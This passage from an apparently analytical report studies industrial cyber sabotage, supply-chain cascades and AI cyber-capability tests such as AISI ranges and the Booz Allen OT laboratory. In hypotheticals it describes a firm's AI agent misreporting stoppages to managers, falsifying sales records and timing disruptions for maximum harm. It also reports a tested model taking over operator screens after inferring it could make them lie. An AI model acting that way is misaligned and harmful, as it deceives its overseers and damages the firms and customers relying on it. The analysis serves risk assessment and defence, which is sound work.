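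*Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* (Albright, Brannan and Walrond, 2010) concluded from international nuclear inspectors' reports that Iran had replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010, more than a tenth of the peak number installed. Officials close to the inspectors said that up to 10% of centrifuges of this type normally broke each year. Natanz therefore seems to have lost about as many extra centrifuges in a few months as it would normally lose in a year.

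Albright and colleagues thought Stuxnet was a reasonable explanation but did not claim to have proved it. They could not confirm that the plant used the motor equipment the malware was designed to find. The centrifuges that failed could instead have been a badly made batch, although that would not explain why they had run for so long beforehand. Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, then Iran's president, did not name Stuxnet but admitted that hostile software had caused problems for "a limited number of our centrifuges".

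The Natanz plant kept running despite the damage. Its output of enriched uranium rose during the months when the centrifuges probably broke and then held steady, although it stayed well below what the machines were designed to produce. By August 2010, the worst-affected part of the plant had still not fully recovered, and the plant was using more raw material for each unit of output. The higher consumption might mean that the remaining centrifuges were working badly, but Albright and colleagues did not know whether Stuxnet was the cause.

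Physical limits and separate protections may have saved many of the centrifuges. A motor takes time to change speed, so a harmful command can end before the motor reaches the commanded speed. Natanz also had safety systems to empty the centrifuges of gas quickly, because a centrifuge that slows down with gas inside can break. Researchers at the security company Symantec told Albright and colleagues that they had found nothing in Stuxnet to stop these systems from removing the gas. Nobody outside Iran knew whether the systems had activated.

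The attackers also had to choose between doing more damage and staying hidden. Help Net Security's *Researcher offers new perspective on Stuxnet-wielding sabotage program* reports speculation by Ralph Langner, a specialist in industrial control security, that the attackers wanted to slow Iran's enrichment and that breaking a great number of centrifuges would have alerted the operators. If he is right, they limited the damage partly on purpose, and such an attack could destroy more than 1,000 centrifuges.

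### Showing operators a false picture

Operators at Natanz saw normal readings while centrifuges were breaking, according to OT Security Notes (2026), a set of lecture notes on industrial security. They might have stopped the centrifuges early if their screens had shown what was happening. Albright and colleagues write that the malware was also designed to switch off warnings about the changes in speed.

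A false reading does no physical harm by itself, but it takes away the operators' chance to limit some other harm. In the cold store, the cooling might fail while the screen still shows the required temperature. The heat would spoil the juice, and nobody would move it in time because of the false reading.

People usually discover the deception when something they can observe directly disagrees with the screen. A worker who walks into the cold store would feel that it was warm. No one can tell by touch whether the juice was heated enough the day before, so the firm needs a laboratory test or a separate thermometer to check. The check is useful only if its data does not come from the suspect system.

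Staff at Natanz were replacing broken centrifuges, but those machines had always broken often, so the failures had an innocent explanation. It is still unclear when Iran realised that it might be under attack. Maersk began closing down networks as soon as it knew of the NotPetya malware, and had contained it within a day. The difference came mostly from the malware rather than from how alert the staff were, because NotPetya made computers unusable while Stuxnet left everything looking normal.

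An AI agent could mislead managers without changing any sensor reading. Suppose the drinks maker's production manager stops looking at the supervisory screens and instead reads a daily summary from the scheduling agent. The agent could leave out a two-hour stoppage on the line, or blame it on a late delivery. The firm could limit this risk by having someone occasionally check the summaries against the original readings, though people tend to check less often when the summaries have always been right.

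### How much the attackers had to know

The people who wrote NotPetya did not need to know anything about shipping to stop work at Maersk. Maersk was one of many companies that the malware reached, and the same code would have disrupted a bank or a hospital. Ransomware gangs don't need to understand warehouses or airports either, because their victims depend on computers and can be disrupted by making those computers unavailable.

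Stuxnet needed far more preparation. If Natanz was the target, Stuxnet's developers knew which controllers and motor equipment the plant used. Albright and colleagues point out that even the inspectors who regularly visited the plant did not have this information. The malware was designed to attack only where it found enough of the right equipment, so it was poorly suited to attacking other plants. It spread to computers well beyond its target, but at the drinks maker's office it would have had no centrifuges to damage.

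Precise physical sabotage is therefore much harder than a crude stoppage, and it is not obviously worse for the victim. The attack on JLR probably cost Britain more than any other cyber event has, while Natanz lost a tenth of its centrifuges and kept producing. The two losses are hard to compare, because Iran's enrichment programme was not run for profit and its accounts are not public. For most manufacturers, though, a stoppage of several weeks is probably a greater threat than an attack as precise as Stuxnet.

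The public record somewhat exaggerates the difference. Large companies have to explain a bad quarter to their investors, and everybody could see that JLR's factories were closed. The evidence from Natanz exists because inspectors were counting the centrifuges, and few factories have outside inspectors who would notice if a tenth of the machines needed replacing. Subtle damage may therefore have happened more often than anyone has reported. Still, most criminals would have found such attacks difficult, so they are probably rare.

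Unlike these attackers, an AI agent inside a firm would start with the operational information its job requires. To schedule well, the drinks maker's agent needs information on which tank feeds which line, when stock is low and which customers complain first. This would be enough to choose a damaging moment for a stoppage. Damaging the juice heater would take engineering knowledge that scheduling does not require, and whether AI makes such knowledge easier to obtain is a separate question.

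Safety systems do little to reduce this risk of stoppages, because in most factories the safe state is a stopped machine. If an agent sent the juice heater a dangerous command, the pressure cut-out would shut the heater down. This would protect the workers and the heater, but the drinks maker would have no juice until somebody found out what had happened and was confident enough to restart the heater.

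## How a disruption spreads between firms and sectors

If a drinks maker's plant stays shut for long enough, the supermarket it supplies runs out of juice and the firm that prints the labels loses its orders. Engineers and economists call a stoppage a cascade when it spreads from one firm or sector to those that depend on it.

A cascade can spread in three ways. Shortages spread from suppliers to buyers, since a bottling plant without bottles has nothing to fill. Lost orders spread from buyers to suppliers. A plant that has stopped buys no sugar or labels, so its suppliers have to cut back even if their own factories are working normally. Most of the loss that Jaguar Land Rover's stoppage caused outside the company fell on suppliers. Distorted information can spread in either direction, even if no machine has stopped. For example, a bottle supplier that receives an inflated order may hire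 a night shift to make bottles that nobody wants.

### Ten days without bottles

Stocks, substitutes and spare capacity can each absorb part of a stoppage. Stocks let a firm keep working until they run out, and substitutes let it continue after that. Spare capacity helps other suppliers step in during the stoppage and helps the firm catch up afterwards.

Suppose the drinks maker now keeps three days' worth of empty bottles instead of two, and four days' worth of finished drinks instead of five. Its bottle supplier then stops completely for ten days. No other firm sells bottles that fit the line, and customers keep buying 240,000 bottles a day. The warehouse has the right mix of juice and soft drinks, the shops hold no reserve of their own, and the trucks run normally.

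| Days | Plant | Shops |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Runs on stored bottles | Fully supplied |
| 4–7 | Idle | Supplied from the warehouse |
| 8–10 | Idle | No deliveries |
| From 11 | Runs on new bottles | Fully supplied, with no reserve behind them |

The plant loses seven days of output, or 1.68 million bottles. Warehouse stock covers 960,000 of them, and the shops go without the other 720,000, which is three days' sales. The label printer and the sugar supplier each lose a week of orders. The drinks maker won't place those orders later, because its line already runs round the clock and can't make up the lost output.

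With the old reserves, the plant would have lost eight days instead of seven, but the shops would still have run short for three. Stock protects only the firms and customers downstream of it. A stock of empty bottles protects both the plant and the shops, but only against problems with the bottle supply. Finished drinks keep the shops supplied whatever has stopped the line, though they don't help the plant. Holding more of either would help, but it would cost money.

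The table also does not show that supply stays vulnerable well beyond day 11, because both stocks are now empty. The bottle supplier may have spare capacity to refill one of them, but the plant has none to refill the other, so for months a single bad day on the line could mean a day of empty shelves. An accident is unlikely to happen just then, but a person or AI system that wanted to do damage could wait until then to act.

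If the firm's own trucks also stop for the same ten days, the shops run short from the first day, because nothing can deliver the four days of drinks in the warehouse. The shops miss 2.4 million bottles instead of 720,000. The plant can still use its three days of empties if it finds somewhere to store the drinks. Otherwise it stops sooner.

The bottle supplier's stoppage makes no difference in this case, since the idle trucks couldn't have fetched the bottles anyway. Two disruptions can therefore do less harm together than the sum of their separate harms. But if the trucks belonged to a haulier that also served rival drinks makers, shops couldn't replace the missing drinks with other brands, and the transport problem would cause a shortage in food retail.

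### Losses passed on after a real attack

NotPetya, the malware that stopped much of Maersk's work in 2017, let economists measure how losses from a cyberattack spread between firms. *Pirates without borders* (Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva, 2023) found that the losses spread from the firms directly hit to their customers, which amplified the initial drop in profits fourfold. Customers with fewer alternative suppliers lost more. Cash reserves and bank credit lines helped firms get through, although money covers expenses such as wages and doesn't replace missing goods.

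Some of the damage to the suppliers was lasting. The working-paper version of *Pirates without Borders* found that affected customers became more likely to end their relationships with the firms that had been hit and to start buying from others. Switching makes the customers more resilient, but the victim may have lost its buyers by the time it restores its computers.

*Cyberattacks and Supply Chain Disruptions* (Liberty Street Economics, 2021), by the same researchers, says the attack spread inadvertently beyond its original target, so nobody chose these firms for their place in the supply chain. The fourfold figure is probably the best available evidence on how far an attack on many firms at once can spread, but it comes from an attack whose victims were largely accidental.

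### Why orders swing more further up the chain

The bullwhip effect is the tendency of orders to vary more at each step from the shopper back to the raw material. Sales of juice may be nearly flat while orders for plastic swing widely. This happens even when every firm acts sensibly, as long as each one forecasts demand from recent orders and adjusts its stock to match.

Chen, Drezner and colleagues (2000), in *Quantifying the Bullwhip Effect in a Simple Supply Chain*, worked out how large the effect must be at a minimum. Their retailer forecasts demand with a moving average, which is the plain average of the last few periods. At the end of each period it orders enough to bring its stock, including goods on the way, up to a target. The target is the forecast for the time an order takes to arrive, plus a safety margin. The result is:

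Var(q) / Var(D) ≥ 1 + 2L/p + 2L²/p²

Here D is customer demand in one period, q is the retailer's order in that period, and p is the number of past periods in the moving average. Var is variance, the average squared distance from the mean. L is the delay, so an order that the retailer places at the end of period t arrives at the start of period t + L.

With L = 2 and p = 5, the sum is 1 + 0.8 + 0.32 = 2.12, so the variance of orders is at least 2.12 times the variance of demand. The typical swing is the square root of the variance, so it is at least about 46% larger for orders than for demand.

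*Analysis of Inventory Models with Limited Demand Information*, a lecture by the paper's co-author Simchi-Levi, gives the steps. Without the safety margin, the target is L times the average demand over the last p periods. Each new period's demand replaces the oldest one in the average, which moves the target by L/p times the difference between them. The retailer orders enough to replace what it has just sold and to cover the change in the target, so its order is (1 + L/p) times the latest demand, minus L/p times the demand that dropped out. If demand is independent across periods, the variance of its orders is (1 + L/p)² + (L/p)² times the variance of demand, which multiplies out to the formula.

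The amplification arises because the retailer treats the latest sale both as stock to replace and, in part, as evidence of future demand. A retailer that kept its target fixed would order exactly what it had sold, which would eliminate this cause of the bullwhip. Averaging over more periods also reduces the amplification. With p = 20, the bound falls to 1.22, although the retailer would then be slow to notice a real change in demand.

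Orders vary more at each step up the supply chain. If each of three firms in a row sees only the orders of the firm below it, the minimum increases at each step multiply. With L = 2 and p = 5 throughout, the last firm's orders vary at least 2.12³, or about 9.5, times as much as shoppers' demand. Sharing the shop's own demand figures with all three firms reduces this to 6.28 times, by Simchi-Levi's formula, but doesn't remove the effect.

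This simple model assumes that the retailer can return surplus stock at no cost and that demand has no trend or seasonal pattern. *Operational Research* (2023), a broad review of the field, notes that the bullwhip effect does not always grow with the delay, although it does in this formula. The review also lists other causes, such as ordering in large batches, price promotions and shortage gaming, in which buyers who expect rationing order more than they need.

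### What a false sale does

False demand has the same effect as real demand. Suppose an AI agent adds 10,000 bottles to one day's sales in the supermarket chain's records. If the chain's software subtracts recorded sales from recorded stock, it orders 10,000 bottles to replace drinks that are still on the shelf. It orders another 4,000 because the forecast has risen. Five days later the false figure drops out of the average and the chain orders 4,000 too few.

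If the drinks maker and the bottle supplier follow the same rule with the same numbers, the extra order grows at each step:

| Who orders | Extra order at first | Change five days later |
|---|---|---|
| Supermarket chain, from the drinks maker | 14,000 | −4,000 |
| Drinks maker, from the bottle supplier | 19,600 | −11,200 |
| Bottle supplier, plastic for this many bottles | 27,440 | −23,520 |

The reversal is arguably worse than the first surge, because a firm that has just added a shift now has too little work even for its normal staff.

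The extra 19,600 bottles are only about 8% of what the drinks maker buys on an ordinary day, and the bottle supplier would probably cope. To do serious harm, the false figures would have to be much larger or cover many shops. Large errors are easier to spot, and unsold drinks pile up where people can see them. If staff count the shelves every night and the software uses their count, only the 4,000 from the forecast gets through, and it cancels out within a week. The danger is greatest in a firm where the same AI can change both the sales and the stock figures.

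The formula of Chen and colleagues describes variability over a long run of ordinary days, so it can't predict the damage from a single false entry. *Mitigating Transient Bullwhip Effects Under Imperfect Demand Forecasts* (2024) separates short-lived amplification from the long-run measure that researchers normally use, because a fluctuation can cost a supply chain money even if it later settles. The same reasoning applies to a fluctuation caused by a false entry.

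A false report of a shortage could spread further than a false sales record. If buyers believe that bottles are about to run out, some will order double, and their orders will seem to confirm the rumour. An attacker would then need to falsify very little, because the buyers would produce the rest of the misleading data.

### Language models as buyers

Firms that let AI agents place their orders may change how strongly a supply chain amplifies swings in orders. Researchers have tested this with the Beer Game, a classroom exercise from the 1960s in which a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory each decide how much to order every week. Only the retailer sees customer demand, and deliveries take about two weeks.

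In *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026) gave all four roles to language models and compared their costs with those of more than 100 students who had played under the same conditions. Earlier models had roughly double the students' costs. With no special preparation, GPT-5 mini had costs 33% lower than the students', and the small open model Qwen-3 4B had costs 77% lower. The students weren't professional buyers, but the paper cites earlier research in which managers did about as well as students.

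Total costs varied widely between identical games. Over 30 games, GPT-5 mini's cost averaged 3,927 but reached 8,644 in the worst one, while Qwen-3 4B's averaged 1,585 and reached 2,847. Long and colleagues then held customer demand constant at four units a week. The agents' orders still differed from run to run, slightly at the retailer and much more at the factory, and the differences grew over the weeks. They call this the "agent bullwhip". Asking the model up to 100 times and taking the most common answer didn't eliminate it, which suggests that the agents lacked a sound ordering rule and that the variation wasn't just random noise.

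A cap on each agent's budget helped, mainly by stopping panic buying after stock ran out. It cut costs by 25% for GPT-5 mini and 41% for the less stable Llama 4 Maverick, but only 3% for Qwen-3 4B. Training on simulated supply chains helped more, bringing Qwen-3 4B's average cost down to 952 and the cost of its worst game down to 1,353. That training pooled experience from all four positions in the chain. The extreme orders persisted when each agent trained separately on its own costs, which is discouraging because separate firms would find it hard to train any other way.

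*Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity* (Jiang, Hong and colleagues, 2026) also found the bullwhip effect, using DeepSeek and GPT models that had been told the range and odds of customer demand and that these would not change. Order variance rose by 74% to 82% along the chain. The agents were much less erratic than human players in earlier experiments. Letting every agent see the others' stocks and backlogs reduced the variance in all four groups of models.

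Long and colleagues report nearly the opposite about stock data, which brought their agents little benefit and often made the swings worse. Data on current customer demand did help. The two teams used different models and instructions, and the agents of Jiang and colleagues each tried to minimise their own costs rather than the whole chain's, so the findings may not conflict much. Even so, a firm can't assume that sharing more data will reduce the swings. Sharing also creates a security risk, because one falsified figure in the shared data can mislead every agent at once.

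*STOCKTAKE* (Deb and Krishnan, 2026) describes the experiment closest to a disruption, a simulation of an electronics importer. Four models (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.4, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Grok 4.5) each ran the importer's purchasing for 26 weeks in 50 different scenarios. They had to infer port congestion, weakening suppliers and jumps in demand from noisy weekly reports, some of which were misleading by design. The supplier scorecard always showed suppliers as one grade better than they were, and a false alarm about a canal looked the same as the first week of a real closure.

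The models correctly named 84% to 88% of the hidden problems, typically within a week. Deb and Krishnan scored the models' costs on a scale where 0 is a simple reorder rule that does not use warnings and 1 is a statistical program given the same reports as the model. The best model scored 0.62 and the worst −0.23, and two of the four did worse than the simple rule. In the scenarios with long port congestion, the importer still ran out of stock in 34% to 43% of the weeks in which a model had correctly identified the problem. In some of those weeks, the shortage was due to the severity of the disruption. In others, the models ordered too late. The two weakest models also seem to have paid more for protection than it was worth.

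The comparison slightly favours the statistical program, which has the exact odds of each kind of trouble, while the models have only a description in words. That doesn't explain why two of the models did worse than a rule that has no information about the odds. *STOCKTAKE* covers only one firm, so it can't show what happens when the firm's suppliers use agents too. *AIM-Bench* (2025), an earlier benchmark of models as inventory managers, covers five kinds of supply chain. Deb and Krishnan summarise it as finding that models show human-like ordering biases, including the bullwhip effect.

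For sabotage, the instability may matter more than the average cost. The buyers in the Beer Game received true demand figures, so their response to false ones is unknown. But if a factory's ordering agent sometimes places a wild order for no reason, one more wild order is poor evidence of tampering. An owner who wants to detect sabotage would do well to first make the agent's orders more predictable, with a budget cap or better training.

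### Models of whole economies

A real economy has many thousands of firms with links in every direction, compared with four or five in the drinks maker's chain. Until recently, economists mostly had figures for whole industries. Now, where firms pay value-added tax, tax records often show who sold how much to whom.

Diem, Borsos and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying firm-level economic systemic risk from nation-wide supply networks*, used such records to reconstruct the links between 91,595 Hungarian companies in 2017. They removed one company at a time in a computer model. Its suppliers lose a buyer, and its customers lose an input. The customers' output falls in proportion to the shortage if the input is essential, as rubber is for tyres, and falls less if it is not, as with consulting. Each of those firms passes its loss on, and the calculation repeats until little changes. The company's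 index of systemic risk is the share of the country's production that the cascade affects.

The index was below 1% for 99.8% of companies, but about 23% for 32 companies. These 32 included both small and large firms, so size alone could not identify them. Their scores are almost the same because most of them depend on one another, and if any one fails, the rest fail too.

The 23% depends heavily on which inputs count as essential. When Diem and colleagues treated every input as essential, 66 companies scored about 42%, but the high-risk group disappeared when they treated none as essential. The model also assumes that nobody replaces the failed company's supply or demand, so the figure is better read as the part of the economy the cascade could reach than as a forecast of lost output.

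The effects measured after an actual disaster were more modest. In *Supply Chain Disruptions*, Carvalho, Nirei and colleagues (2021) studied the earthquake that struck north-eastern Japan in March 2011, using a credit agency's records on roughly half of all Japanese firms, including their suppliers and customers. They compared sales growth over the following year between firms with trading partners in the disaster area and firms with only distant connections to it.

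Carvalho and colleagues report that after Japan's 2011 earthquake, sales growth was 3.8 percentage points lower for firms with suppliers in the disaster area and 3.1 points lower for firms with customers there. One step further along the supply chain, it was still 2.8 points lower for the customers' customers and 2.1 points lower for the suppliers' suppliers, so the effects of missing inputs and lost orders had spread well beyond the coast. The four worst-hit prefectures produce only 4.6% of Japan's output, but they estimate that the disaster reduced national growth by 0.47 percentage points. In their model, the reduction would have been 0.21 points without supply links between the area and the rest of the country.

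Links between firms more than doubled the damage, but the earthquake, tsunami and nuclear accident together reduced growth by only half a percentage point. That is hard to reconcile with the Hungarian model, in which single companies each endanger 23% of the economy. Japan and Hungary differ, and sales growth over a year isn't the same measure as production at risk. But much of the gap probably arises because the model leaves out how people respond to a shock, by running down stocks, repairing machines and finding other suppliers. Carvalho and colleagues found that firms with partners in the disaster area tended to form new trading relationships.

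### When failures are simultaneous and deliberate

These studies fit sabotage poorly in one respect, because the failures they examine are not coordinated. Diem and colleagues model the failure of one company at a time, and an earthquake disrupts whichever firms are nearby. An attacker that controls assets in several firms could stop them together, and the substitutes that absorb a single failure might then be unavailable.

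Suppose the drinks maker has added a second bottle supplier. Each supplier delivers half the bottles and can raise its output by half if the other fails. If either supplier stops for ten days, the plant still gets 75% of the bottles it needs. The shortfall is two and a half days' worth of bottles, which the three-day stock covers, so the plant loses no output. If both stop for the same ten days, the plant again loses seven days of output, and the shops again run short for three days.

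If the second supplier stops just after the first has recovered, and the plant has not rebuilt its stock, the plant loses only two days of output and the warehouse keeps the shops supplied. Each supplier is out for ten days in both cases, and the only difference is whether the outages overlap.

Fialkowski, Havlin and Thurner (2026), in *Catastrophic disruption cascades driven by the nonlinearity of systemic risk*, looked for this effect across a whole country. They applied a version of the Hungarian method to tax records on 86,385 firms in Ecuador and compared the damage from joint failures with the sum of the damage from separate ones. In the most extreme pair, the separate failures put a combined 0.36% of national production at risk, while the joint failure put 94% at risk, 257 times as much.

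Such pairs are rare. In a random sample of two million, 0.14% showed more than fourfold amplification, and most of those did little damage in total. Across all pairs, the effect raised the average risk by 0.71%. An attacker who stopped firms without knowing how they were connected would therefore usually do about as much harm as the separate stoppages added together, and sometimes less.

The 94% is also an upper bound. Fialkowski and colleagues had no data on stocks, delivery times or imports, and their model leaves out prices, which would let the most important firms outbid others for scarce supplies. They note that the largest cascades might take months to unfold. Leaving out stocks is a serious omission for a ten-day stoppage, since the drinks maker has seven days of reserves. It matters less if both firms stay shut for three months, but by then importers and rival producers would have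 had time to respond. The worst period is probably after stocks run out and before replacements arrive.

How much an AI system could exploit this depends on which data and systems it can access. The tax records are confidential, and an agent inside the drinks maker would know the firm's own suppliers and customers but little about theirs. An agent on a logistics platform that many firms share would know much more.

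Shared software could also cause a damaging combination of firms to fail without anyone selecting them. Competing bottle makers do similar work and may well buy the same scheduling software, so a fault or a hostile agent in that software could stop the firms that would otherwise stand in for each other. This is a common-cause failure, in which several safeguards fail at once because they share a weakness. The models can't be used to estimate how often this would happen, because neither country's tax records show which firms run the same software.

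Once an earthquake ends, people can see what is broken and start to repair it. A hostile AI agent that still has its access could interfere with the recovery. For example, if a drinks maker switches to a new bottle supplier, an agent that places the order would have the supplier's name and the delivery date before the first bottles arrive.

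## What AI agents have done in industrial tests, intrusions and war games

The drinks maker's ordering agent can cancel bottle deliveries with its own login, but it would have to get past the barriers between the office network and the plant to change the juice heater's temperature. Most tests of AI attacks on industry measure how well a model can cross such barriers. The results are relevant both to attacks by outsiders using AI and to how far a firm's own agent could go beyond the access it has.

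### Cooling Tower

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests AI models on simulated networks called cyber ranges. Each range contains a chain of weaknesses that the model has to work through by itself. One range, The Last Ones, represents an office network and has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. Another, Cooling Tower, has seven steps and leads through ordinary IT systems to an industrial control system.

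As of April 2026, no model had finished Cooling Tower. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the US company Anthropic, was the first to finish the office range, in three of ten attempts. It got stuck in the IT part of Cooling Tower, so AISI cautioned that the failure did not necessarily show that the model was weak at attacking industrial equipment. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 failed at the same stage, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*.

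A month later, a newer version of Mythos Preview completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts and the office range in 6 of 10. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* notes that such jumps can happen without a new model release. If a firm reviews its risks only when a new model comes out, its review could therefore be out of date within weeks.

With only ten attempts, a model whose true success rate was anywhere between about 7% and 65% could plausibly have succeeded three times. AISI also limited each attempt on its ranges to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. Performance was still improving at that limit, so the model might have done better with a higher one.

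Conditions in Cooling Tower otherwise favored the model, which started with access to a small, undefended network. AISI says its ranges lacked active defenders, defensive tools and penalties for setting off alerts, among other things. There were also no plant staff to intervene. In a real plant, an operator who saw the filling line change speed for no reason would phone an engineer, who might disconnect the network.

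The early failures came in the IT part, which a firm's own AI agent could skip if it had permission to write to the plant's systems. The three completed runs show that Mythos Preview could carry out the industrial steps at least some of the time, but not how difficult they were for the model. AISI could learn more by starting a model at the edge of the control system and counting how often it completed the remaining steps.

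### A harder office network

AISI then built a much tougher range, Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. It has no planted route for an attacker to find. AISI spent five months building it and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

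AISI announced in December 2026 that two models had taken administrative control of the computers in the research part of its hardened cyber range, without being told how. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts and GPT-6 Astra in every run it finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives a median of 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

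AISI listed many caveats. It had disabled the models' safeguards and switched off one of Windows' main protections, which did not work well in the simulation. A configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. The network was small, with no cloud services or real users. It ran automated protection software, but no person or AI responded to incidents.

The absence of a security team probably matters most. Fifteen hours is long enough for an alert team to notice an intruder and cut off its access, though many firms have nobody watching overnight. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said the result did not prove that AI could reliably compromise any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their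 own.

Zero Energy is not an industrial range, so it can't show what the Astra models would do in a factory. They would probably still score well on Cooling Tower, because earlier models failed in its IT part and the Astra models are evidently very good at IT, but this is a guess. The latest public score for Cooling Tower appears to be from May.

Safeguards on commercial models may also hold attackers back for only a limited time. Haigh expects open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, to roughly match Astra's cyber ability during 2027. He bases this on AISI's finding that open-weight models trail the best models by four to six months.

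### A model factory in Virginia

Booz Allen Hamilton, a US technology and consulting firm, has tested AI models on real industrial equipment in an isolated laboratory in Chantilly, Virginia, that stood in for a manufacturing plant. It published preliminary findings on 6 October 2026. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* describes a laboratory with hundreds of IT and operational technology (OT) devices, including controllers, a supervisory system, a motor drive and a robotic arm. The network had separate office and plant zones, as in a working factory.

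The models met all eight objectives Booz Allen had set. In one run, a model breached the outer edge of the network and was acting inside the control zone just over 16 minutes later. In another, a model found the robotic arm and moved it within minutes. According to InfoCom's *Η Booz Allen προειδοποιεί για ταχύτατες επιθέσεις AI σε βιομηχανικά συστήματα* (2026), an article from a Greek technology outlet, the operators gave the models the boundaries of the network and general directions, but no source code or technical documents. InfoCom, citing The Register, adds that Booz Allen used two models from leading providers and declined to name them.

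People approved every action with a physical effect. InfoCom reports that they also approved each use of a security flaw. This makes the tests weaker evidence of what a model can do alone, because an engineer who reads each request may catch a mistake that would otherwise have ended the run. If the 16 minutes included time spent waiting for approval, the model worked faster than the figure suggests.

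The models mostly used the devices' own commands and default passwords, as a skilled engineer could have done. Booz Allen thinks they made attacks faster and reduced the expertise they require, because one run combined work that had previously taken several specialists and multiple days. Help Net Security mentions no human team that attempted the same objectives, so the difference is hard to measure.

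Speed would still weaken one of the defender's traditional advantages. CSET's *Destructive Cyber Operations and Machine Learning*, a report from a Georgetown University research centre, recommended that US government specialists hunt for intruders in industrial networks, partly because attackers had to spend long periods exploring them. A week-long hunt would be of little use if an attacker could explore the network and act within an afternoon. But Booz Allen's laboratory was far smaller than many industrial networks, and a model might need much longer to explore a refinery's network.

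The tests also showed how much authority one piece of software can accumulate. A model found that a gateway in the supervisory system already had trusted connections to 14 devices, including every controller the model had identified. The model recognised that it could send the controllers real commands and at the same time "make the operator screens lie".

It did change what appeared on the screens, but by taking them over completely, which any operator would notice. *The Factory Is Still Running*, an opinion article in Eurasia Review, points out that the model inferred it could mislead operators, but nobody tested whether false process readings, such as a believable but wrong temperature, would deceive a real one.

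Firewalls, the division of the network into zones and protection software on individual computers slowed the models, blocked some actions or flagged unusual activity. One controller at first rejected a command to stop. In another run, a motor would not start remotely because someone had set it to local control. The models often found another way, but each failed attempt takes time and may leave a trace, which could give staff on duty a chance to step in before a production line stops.

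Booz Allen has a commercial interest in these results. Its *OT Cybersecurity for Business* describes the security services it sells for factories and utilities, and it had promoted a new defence product alongside an earlier report on AI attackers. It also chose the objectives and the laboratory, and Eurasia Review notes that other researchers would have to repeat the tests to show how widely the results apply. Because the score was perfect, the tests also can't show where the models' ability ends. Eight harder objectives, a few of which the models failed, would have been more informative.

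The results may not extend to most models either. Booz Allen had earlier tested 18 models on an office network. In the harder version, the model had no stolen password and had to break in from outside, and only Claude Mythos succeeded, according to The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen's own AI threat ranking*. The article also reports that inexpensive extra software could overturn the ranking of the models, so a low score for a model on its own is only mildly reassuring.

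### Plans and puzzles

The security company Frenos tested whether models could plan an attack, which is much easier than carrying one out. Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts* reports that Frenos ran 16,980 tests on ten models, including 2,520 that asked for a complete plan for attacking industrial systems such as water treatment or power distribution. The three best commercial models produced plans that Frenos judged workable 89.5% to 92.9% of the time. The rate was 36.2% for the best foreign open-weight model and 5.2% for the best American one.

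Frenos asked the models for the plans and supplied the information they needed, so the word "plot" in the headline wrongly suggests that they schemed on their own initiative. Some plans left out critical steps or assumed access that the attacker did not have. At the drinks maker, for example, a plan that began with the plant manager's password would be useless to someone without it. Frenos says the study did not show that AI could find targets or carry out attacks without human direction.

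Alias Robotics' *Dragos OT CTF 2025* claims that the company's AI system finished in the top ten of an industrial security competition against human experts. This suggests that AI systems could already handle some specialised industrial problems in 2025, although the company is reporting on its own system. Contests test practical skill, but on prepared problems that competitors know have solutions. An intruder in a real plant may spend days on a route that leads nowhere.

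### AI use in a real intrusion

In the clearest real case, which Dragos reported in May 2026, an attacker used commercial AI models, mostly Anthropic's Claude, against several Mexican government organisations. TeckNexus' *AI-Assisted OT Attacks* reports that an unidentified attacker targeted nine government organisations and a water utility between December 2025 and February 2026. The AI mapped the organisations' networks and identified a management interface in the water sector as a possible route to the control systems.

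Dragos found no evidence that the attacker reached those systems. The AI reduced the time and expertise needed to find the target and plan an approach, but it didn't invent a new way to break in. A human attacker ran the campaign, and the attempt on the water utility seems to have failed before it could affect any equipment. TeckNexus's summary says that AI models "autonomously targeted SCADA systems", which could easily mislead readers into thinking that an AI took control of a water plant by itself.

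The case is still worrying because finding a valuable industrial target already helps an attacker. An intruder who knows office computers but not water treatment could overlook the most important system, and an AI can point it out. Process Online's *Adversaries leveraging public AI tools to target OT systems* reports that Dragos saw the greatest risk for organisations without basic protections, since AI can quickly apply known techniques to exposed systems with weak or default passwords. Booz Allen's models relied on similar weaknesses, which makes it more likely that the results are relevant to poorly protected plants outside the laboratory.

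Several recent attacks caused physical harm, but nobody has publicly shown that AI was involved. Help Net Security reports that over six months attackers disrupted water and wastewater utilities in at least seven US states, causing flooding and loss of pressure, and disabled a British gas-turbine plant for four days. Yeni Şafak reports that hackers manipulated refrigeration in French supermarkets to spoil food and start fires. This is a rare public case of deliberate spoilage, and it closely resembles what could happen in the drinks maker's cold store.

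It is hard to know how many such attackers used AI. A refrigerator receives the same command whether a person or a model wrote it, so the victim's records may not show which. Investigators may need the attacker's files or the AI company's logs. Some attacks that seem to be the work of people alone may have involved AI, but journalists can also call an attack AI-powered with little evidence. Engadget says this of an attack on the UK's Department for Work and Pensions, in one sentence and without giving a source. Even if it is right, the reported damage was to online services rather than industrial equipment.

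### Red Kraken

All these tests and intrusions concern breaking into systems. An attacker who wanted to disrupt a whole transport network would also have to choose targets, and a war game in Washington tried to examine that choice. *Red Kraken*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a US think tank, describes the game, which CSIS ran on 21 July 2026. Members of two House of Representatives committees played the US government. The attacker was an AI agent, also called Red Kraken, that CSIS had trained on Chinese military doctrine and records of more than 150 Chinese cyber operations.

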